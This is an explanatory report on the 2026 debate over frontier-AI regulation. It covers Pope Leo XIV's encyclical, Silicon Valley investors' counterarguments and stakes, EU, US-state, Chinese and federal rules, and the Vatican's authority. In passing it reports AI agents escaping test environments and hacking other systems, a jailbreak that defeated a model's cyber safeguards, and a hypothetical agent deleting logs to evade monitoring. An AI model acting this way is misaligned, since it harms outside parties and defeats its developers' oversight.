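# Regulating frontier AI: the case made by governments and the pope, and the arguments of Silicon Valley investors

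## The dispute and the people in it

On 25 May 2026 the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, among the weightiest documents a pope issues. Leo had signed this one ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, as the Vatican noted in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* dealt with workers and employers in the Industrial Revolution. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia reported in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) that Leo's encyclical asks for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight of the companies that build AI, and rules out leaving irreversible, lethal decisions to machines. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch and welcomed the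 criticism.

Four days later, four technology investors discussed the letter on *All-In*, a podcast with close ties to the Trump White House. David Sacks agreed with Leo that the great danger of AI is the concentration of power, but disagreed about the remedy, because he thought a government with authority over AI models would be the party most likely to abuse it. The show notes titled the discussion "Who guards the guardians?" (All-In, 2026). Bill Gurley, the guest that day, added that Leo XIII had misjudged the Industrial Revolution and was a poor model for the current pope. Peter Thiel was not on the podcast, but at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June he accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026).

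### Frontier AI and its builders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. In December 2026, the strongest models open to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models answer questions and also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models had gone from barely managing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI firms. He saw similar gains in biology, law and mathematics. Attackers can use the same abilities. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether a model will help someone break into a computer network or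 design a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them.

A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers send in requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. When Calacanis, the podcast's moderator, said that China led in "open source" AI, Chamath Palihapitiya corrected him, saying that the Chinese lead in open weights. Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild it, whereas a developer can release a model's weights and keep the training data and methods secret.

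Whether a model is open-weight or closed matters for almost every rule discussed below. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, so it can watch for misuse, repair faults or withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is on thousands of private computers, nobody can recall it, and users can train its safeguards away. But those users do not depend on a company that might raise its prices, read their data or cut off the service. Sacks and Gurley value that independence, and both fear that safety rules will end in a ban on open-weight models.

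### How venture investors earn their money

The pope's opponents in this dispute are mostly venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies and profit if a few of them grow very large. A venture firm raises a fund from backers such as pension funds and university endowments, spreads it over many private companies, and often waits a decade or longer for a company to list its shares on a stock exchange or for a larger firm to buy it. The venture firm charges its backers a yearly fee and keeps a share of the profit.

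Most venture investments return little. If a fund puts $20 million into each of thirty companies, and twenty-nine fail outright while one returns eighty times the money, the fund's $600 million becomes $1.6 billion, all of it from a single company. An investor in this position can absorb many failures, but its profit depends on backing the one enormous success and on nothing holding that company back.

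Eighty-fold returns are rare, but Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, has had one. *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn* (Dina, 2026) describes how the firm put about $600 million into Elon Musk's SpaceX over nearly twenty years, starting around 2008, when SpaceX had almost run out of cash. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a value near $1.8 trillion. Founders Fund owned about three per cent, worth more than $50 billion on paper.

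Regulation can lower or raise the value of an investor's holdings in AI, depending on what they are. A government review before release delays revenue. In the spring of 2026 the White House considered a 90-day review of new frontier models. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in their field. Paperwork costing $5 million would barely affect OpenAI but could put a company of twenty people out of business. A ban on open-weight models would deprive small companies of cheap models to build products on. But a rule that keeps newcomers out also makes a share in an established laboratory more valuable.

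### The speakers and their interests

Leo XIV, the first pope born in the United States, leads about 1.4 billion Catholics. He studied mathematics, and within days of his election he called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. He has no investment fund to protect, but his church has an interest in being heard, and Vatican officials have spent a decade in talks with Silicon Valley companies. Some critics saw Olah's presence at the launch as papal approval of Anthropic, though Winfield and colleagues also quoted Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, who compared it to an audience with a head of state.

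Thiel co-founded the data company Palantir and made his name at the online payments firm PayPal. His holdings fit awkwardly with his politics. In October 2026 he gave closed-door lectures in Nashville in which he cast AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government", as Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Yet Anthropic named his firm, Founders Fund, among the co-leaders of a round that raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Founders Fund therefore owns part of the laboratory best known for asking governments to regulate it. The fund's largest position is in SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in frontier AI.

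Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's *The Power Brokers* lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Musk's AI company xAI and the AI laboratory SSI among its holdings. By the firm's own count, companies in its AI portfolio make up 44 per cent of the value of all AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, though a16z owns only part of each. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, according to his biography in a16z's *Marc Andreessen*. In November 2025, before the encyclical appeared, he posted a jibe at Pope Leo and later deleted it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group hostile to the large technology companies.

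Among the investors, Sacks has held the most public power. He founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency during Trump's first year back in office. In March 2026 Trump named him co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of a council that advises the president on science and technology. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Andreessen and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, among the members. Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI while he shaped AI policy, according to the NPR report in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The government allowed this by granting him ethics waivers, which let an official work on matters that affect his own holdings. Kathleen Clark, an expert on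 government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including Amazon and xAI, at a heavy cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the arrangement. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which is critical of its subjects, as its title suggests, lists the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments.

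Gurley spent a couple of decades at the venture firm Benchmark before handing over to younger partners. He now runs a small policy institute and a grant programme for people who want to change careers. He is well known for a talk against regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A partner who steps back from a venture firm may keep a share in its older funds, so retirement does not by itself make him disinterested.

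Palihapitiya and Calacanis described their own interests, more or less in passing, in the podcast episode that StationLM transcribed as *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs 8090, which sells large companies software that can switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. 8090 has also begun to prepare for open-weight models. Calacanis has a stake in Abacus, which builds machines that insurers and hospitals use to run AI on their own premises. Both businesses would gain from a market with many interchangeable models and lose from one that two or three laboratories control. Both men said they wanted a market with many models, and they may well want it for other reasons too.

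### What "regulation" can mean

Regulation here means rules that a state can enforce, as opposed to a company's promises or a pope's moral teaching. The rules can take quite different forms.

| Form | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish certain facts about their models | A company must post the results of its safety tests |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell an authority about serious failures | A laboratory has 72 hours to report that an agent escaped its test environment |
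| Outside audit | Independent examiners check what a developer claims | An auditor repeats a company's bioweapons tests |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm they cause | A hospital sues after a model helps criminals lock its records |
| Licensing | Developers need official permission to release a model, or to train it | An agency approves each new model, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines |
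| Ban on a use | Nobody may use AI for a named purpose | No weapon may choose and kill a human target by itself |
| Pause | Developers stop building more capable models for a time | Work toward superintelligence halts until people understand the risks better |

A disclosure law lets the company decide when to release its model, while a licensing law gives that decision to an official. The fear of an overbearing regulator therefore applies fully to licensing but hardly at all to disclosure. Courts can enforce liability without a new agency, but they act after the harm has occurred. Open-weight models complicate several of these approaches. Their developers often cannot see the incidents they would have to report, and a judge would have to decide who is liable for a model that someone else has altered.

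The speakers accepted some of these forms and rejected others. Sacks opposed an "FDA for AI" because he expected its definition of safety to expand to cover opinions, but in the same conversation he said he would use antitrust law "very aggressively" if one or two companies came to dominate the market. Calacanis thought the pope's requests on child safety and autonomous weapons were hardly open to debate. Palihapitiya objected that a regulator who understands the technology less well than the companies do will lose to them. When Calacanis asked Gurley how he would regulate AI, Gurley talked about Anthropic's motives instead.

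Andreessen's position is harder to classify. He has attacked the "50-state patchwork" of American AI laws, and in the same post he called federal legislation "essential". He may support regulation, but a federal law could also mainly preempt, or override, state laws while adding few new duties. Sacks wants "a single federal or national framework", which is ambiguous in the same way. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist and a critic of the technology industry, wants the pause in the last row of the table.

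Those who favour regulation also disagree with one another. Anthropic at first backed laws on transparency and limits on chip exports. In June 2026 Amodei judged such measures insufficient, and by November he was proposing principles for legislation on frontier AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial rivalry makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but did not want Amodei to set the pace.

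### Arguments and interests

Karpf's reason was that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investors also accuse Anthropic of self-interest, and critics accuse the investors of the same. Self-interest is grounds for suspicion in each case, but even a man with 400 investments can make a sound argument, with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them.

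A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a claim. Gurley said on the podcast that the working week has shortened greatly since 1891. Anyone can look that up, so his career has no bearing on it. Sacks's warning about a three-month review is a forecast, and his firm might lose money if the government ignored the warning, so it needs support from people without that stake. Anthropic's warnings about its own models call for the same caution, since they rest heavily on tests the company runs itself.

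It is also hard to tell whether these investors would gain or lose from regulation. If it would entrench the leading laboratories, as Sacks and Gurley argue, it would benefit Thiel's stake in Anthropic and Andreessen's in OpenAI, and both men are arguing against part of their own financial interest. But it would hurt their stakes in smaller companies, and an outsider cannot work out the net effect. Bannon, who had lobbied against Sacks's policies at Trump's Florida club, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest did not trouble him much: "My bigger problem is his judgment."

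## What governments already require of frontier developers

The European Union, California and China already had binding laws on AI when Pope Leo asked for them, and New York had enacted one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. US federal policy on frontier models consists of an executive order, voluntary pledges and one use of export-control law, which took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

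The European and American statutes identify frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Training consists of a very large number of additions and multiplications, which a developer can count fairly accurately. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform in a month at a normal rate of use. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, but a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet know the model's abilities.

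### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, give other firms the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-weight developers from the first two requirements if the licence is free and open and the model poses no "systemic risk".

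Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting it. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, partly by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

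A code of practice from July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can cite the code as evidence of compliance, while other developers have to show compliance some other way. Signatories must report within two days if a model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death.

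The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, examine models, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies still do not need permission to release a model in Europe.

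The first large case may concern what happens before a model's release. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so the companies could argue that the law did not yet apply. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which arguably includes an agent reaching a stranger's server, even if nobody meant to test it there. The exemption also may not apply if the agents ran on models already on sale.

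### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

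The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. California lets each developer set its own limits on such risks. The attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

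Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes catastrophic harm, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is hurt as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

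New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the act close to California's law. The amended act keeps California's thresholds and most of its duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, with which large developers must file a statement about themselves. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could still preempt both laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

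### China

China's main rules apply to services and contain no compute threshold. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes practically every chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

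Much of the assessment concerns speech. The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under the testing guidance, companies ask the model banks of questions and check, among other things, that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-made content. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations.

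China comes closest of these jurisdictions to licensing, because in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept its filing before it opens a chatbot to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes vetting models before release, describes the Chinese government as holding a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. The Measures support that description for public services, but they apply much less to a laboratory that trains a dangerous model without releasing it.

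China has no general AI law, but the Chinese news site ifeng reported on 3 November 2026 that the country's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could extend to training and internal testing.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It provides for a 30-day review instead of the 90-day review that Sacks had warned against, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

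*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires agencies to build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" will get the model early. The government's access period comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

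Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. Trump could hardly have gone further by executive order alone, because a compulsory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. But the order does set up tests, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that a government benchmark for dangerous models is the groundwork that a compulsory system would require.

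### Export controls on Anthropic

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

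*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' differing accounts of the cause. Sacks said a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

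Anthropic later conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found the technique, and that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the letter did little to keep the ability from attackers, who could have used another model. Sacks's account may still explain why officials lost patience.

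Export law normally governs goods and technical information that leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to. Violations can bring civil fines of over $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

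It is doubtful that these rules apply to a chatbot, because a customer abroad receives only answers, never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as its release. One of the regulations in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The government's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through "distillation", in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. But the regulations do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

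Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible, and suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. He wrote this before the letter became public. The letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the department's claim of jurisdiction novel. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

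Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June, letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. In its letter, Commerce noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The same day, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

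### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies pledged internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

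The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force agreed some with the companies. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies can ignore the Accord without breaking any law. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which might make the companies more likely to keep their pledges.

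### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, thinks Washington already has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models (Conner, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, he complains that the government has kept the framework under the June order secret, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. He makes the licensing argument more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he concedes that no single step creates such a system but holds that the steps together do.

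Neither the June order nor the Accord requires developers to get official permission for anything, and the order states this directly. The Commerce letter did explicitly impose a licence requirement, but only on one company and only for foreign users. It came three days after release, so it worked more like a product recall.

Conner's better evidence is what OpenAI did next. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Nobody has produced evidence of a threat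 against OpenAI, and Conner infers one from how officials treated Anthropic. The inference is fair because, by Sacks's own account, officials made a request, the company refused, and an order followed. OpenAI could see without being told that a second refusal might have similar consequences.

People who share few of Conner's politics saw the June order the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described it as "de facto involuntary licensing" and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

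Still, two cases within a month are weak grounds for calling this a "system". OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep on good terms with Washington, and a court might have rejected the legal theory behind the letter. "Licensing" is also a loose term for what happened, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision by some date and appeal against it, and neither company could do any of that. Conner is right that for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 frontier developers released models when officials let them. Whether that is still true depends on what would happen to a developer that declined a request to wait and released its model anyway.

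### One developer under every regime

Larkspur AI, a hypothetical company in San Francisco, has revenue of $800 million in 2026. It has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. It plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 February 2027, and it has not signed the Accord. In March, an agent running on the model inside the company escapes its test environment and breaks into a supplier's server. It also deletes log entries to avoid detection by Larkspur's monitoring, but nobody is hurt.

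| Regime | Before release | After the incident | Largest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce its risks; publish a summary of the training data | Report without undue delay if the incident is serious; within five days for a serious breach under the code of practice | $24 million, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, by release day, a report on the model | Report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
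| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, plus a statement to the new state office | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | Nothing, unless Larkspur serves the public there | Nothing | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | May offer the government up to 30 days' access | Nothing | None |
| Export controls | Nothing, until a letter arrives | Obtain a licence for foreign users if Commerce demands one | Loss of the model's sales, and heavy penalties for defying the letter |
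| White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing | None |

If the log entries had not been deleted, the incident would have involved no deception or injury, and Larkspur might not have had to report it to California or New York, even though its software had broken into another company. Even with the deletion, Larkspur's lawyers could argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

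A less formal measure can also cost a developer more than a formal fine. For Larkspur, the European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $24 million, and the Commission would have to establish an infringement first. An export-control letter like Anthropic's requires no finding that the company broke any law. If all of Larkspur's revenue came from this model, eighteen days without it would cost the company about $39 million.

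## What authority a pope has over AI

None of the penalties Larkspur faces comes from Rome. If Leo XIV asked the company to hold back its new model, it could refuse and lose only goodwill. But a pope has several kinds of power. He rules a tiny state and governs a worldwide church, Catholics owe his teaching a degree of assent, his diplomats deal with most of the world's governments, and lawmakers listen to him.

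### Vatican City and the Church's own institutions

The pope is an absolute monarch in Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre and has fewer than a thousand residents. The city-state has had its own rules on AI since 1 January 2025, when Francis was pope. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) bind the Governorate, which runs the city-state, along with its courts, scientific bodies, staff, suppliers and contractors. The guidelines ban AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, or that excludes people with disabilities. Judges may use AI to organise their work and search case law, but only judges may interpret the law, weigh evidence and rule. The Vatican health service must tell patients about the AI it uses. AI-made texts, pictures and music must be marked "IA", the Italian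 abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

Other articles protect the Church. One forbids any use of AI that conflicts with the pope's mission, and another forbids AI-made content that damages the honour or reputation of the pope, the Church or the state. Sacks predicted that an American regulator would stretch "safety" to cover opinions, and the Vatican did roughly that in its first set of rules. These articles mainly restrict officials and contractors, so they limit few people's speech. If a legislature applied the same rules to the general public, they would conflict with constitutional free-speech protections in most democracies.

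The guidelines set no penalty for breaking them. A commission of five officials gives opinions on proposed uses of AI, reports on its effects every six months and drafts the laws that will put the guidelines into practice. Vatican City State called the guidelines a "compass" for that legislation. RECOWA News pointed out that they do not cover the whole Roman Curia, the Church's central administration. In May 2026 Leo set up a separate commission of seven Vatican bodies. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary by the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026), describes this commission as an organ of internal governance.

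Canon law, the Church's own legal system, gives the pope full authority over the Church worldwide, though he has no police outside the Vatican and relies on bishops to carry out his orders. The Vatican has already discouraged priests from writing their homilies with AI. The American bishops' directives forbid Catholic hospitals to perform abortions or sterilisations, and a similar directive could forbid them to let a model choose a patient's treatment without a doctor. By the Catholic Health Association's count, these hospitals care for more than one in seven American hospital patients, so such a directive would matter to companies that sell medical AI. But it would govern only how hospitals use models, and laboratories could go on training and releasing them as before.

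### The assent Catholics owe an encyclical

Catholics do not regard everything a pope writes as infallible. Popes very rarely define a dogma, and the last to do so was Pius XII in 1950. An encyclical normally belongs to the pope's ordinary teaching, to which Catholics owe what the Second Vatican Council called "religious submission" of mind and will, meaning that they should presume the teaching is right and make a serious effort to understand and accept it. The council added that a teaching's weight depends on the kind of document, how often the pope repeats it and how he words it. Spadaro notes that an encyclical carries more authority than a doctrinal note such as *Antiqua et Nova*, in which two Vatican departments set out much of the Church's thinking on AI in January 2025.

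The duty is strongest for moral principles and weaker for judgments about policy, which theologians call prudential judgments. These apply a principle to particular circumstances, so they depend on facts that may change or that the pope may get wrong. A Catholic has to accept that society must protect people from exploitation, but a faithful Catholic who has run an AI company may know more than Leo does about whether such companies will protect their users without an outside auditor. The American bishops drew this distinction in *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons. They opposed any first use of those weapons, but said that such applications of principle did not carry the same moral authority as the principles themselves.

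A Catholic can therefore share Sacks's opposition to an "FDA for AI" without dissenting from doctrine. It would be harder to reject every legal limit on AI without dissenting, because Leo presents some legal framework as a requirement. A Catholic who wants no such framework would have to explain how else society should protect the people at risk.

Even a clear duty may not change what Catholics think. Paul VI condemned contraception as a matter of moral doctrine in the 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 8 per cent of American Catholics called contraception morally wrong.

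### Diplomacy without a vote

The Holy See, the pope's government of the worldwide Church, is legally distinct from Vatican City and has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. It has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964, so its delegates can speak in the General Assembly but cannot vote. It can also join treaties, and in 2017 it ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day it opened for signature. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A treaty on AI would have the same weakness if the United States and China stayed out, and the Holy See has no formal diplomatic relations with China.

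*AI Confesses Without Penance*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European policy, presents Pope Leo as filling a vacuum in global AI governance. It argues that the United States has withdrawn from multilateral work on AI and that the EU lacks the power to compel the United States or China. But the EU can at least fine companies, which the Holy See cannot do. *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*, published by The Next Web, claims more modestly that Vatican diplomats have influence in parts of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia where the EU's AI Act does not apply. The leading frontier developers are not in those regions, but governments there buy AI, make rules for its use and vote at the UN.

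The pope can bring people together on AI more easily than he can bind them to rules. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government joined it as the first signatories, and Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023. The signatories endorse six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call provides no way to enforce them, which The Next Web criticised. The White House Accord is also voluntary, but it sets dates for companies to hire auditors.

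Leo has kept up this approach. He sent messages to the UN's AI for Good summit in 2025 and 2026, and in the second he described the encyclical as the product of listening to people who work with AI, according to Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026). At the encyclical's launch, he accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together", as his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) records. Such invitations can be risky, Nicol Turner Lee noted in *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, the Washington research institute, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had its own reasons to want the pope's company. She also suggested that the Vatican could refuse a platform to companies that ignore its ethical concerns. That might matter to a company that wants to look responsible, but it would not hurt one that does not care about its reputation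 with Catholics.

### Lawmakers and voters

Legislatures would have to enact most of what Leo wants. In June 2025, a few weeks after his election, he warned legislators from 68 countries that AI must not undermine human dignity, Catholic News Agency reported. On 21 August 2026 he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, which was founded in 2010 and offers Christians in public office religious training and a way to meet one another.

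In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) said the legislators' task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He said good laws would protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and strengthen democratic institutions. He wanted local, national and international oversight, so that no single ideology or interest could dictate the values built into AI. He also warned that poorer countries might come to depend on richer ones for the technology, and asked for policies that support marriage and families. He mentioned no bill, agency or compute threshold, so supporters of California's disclosure law and supporters of licensing could both have quoted the speech.

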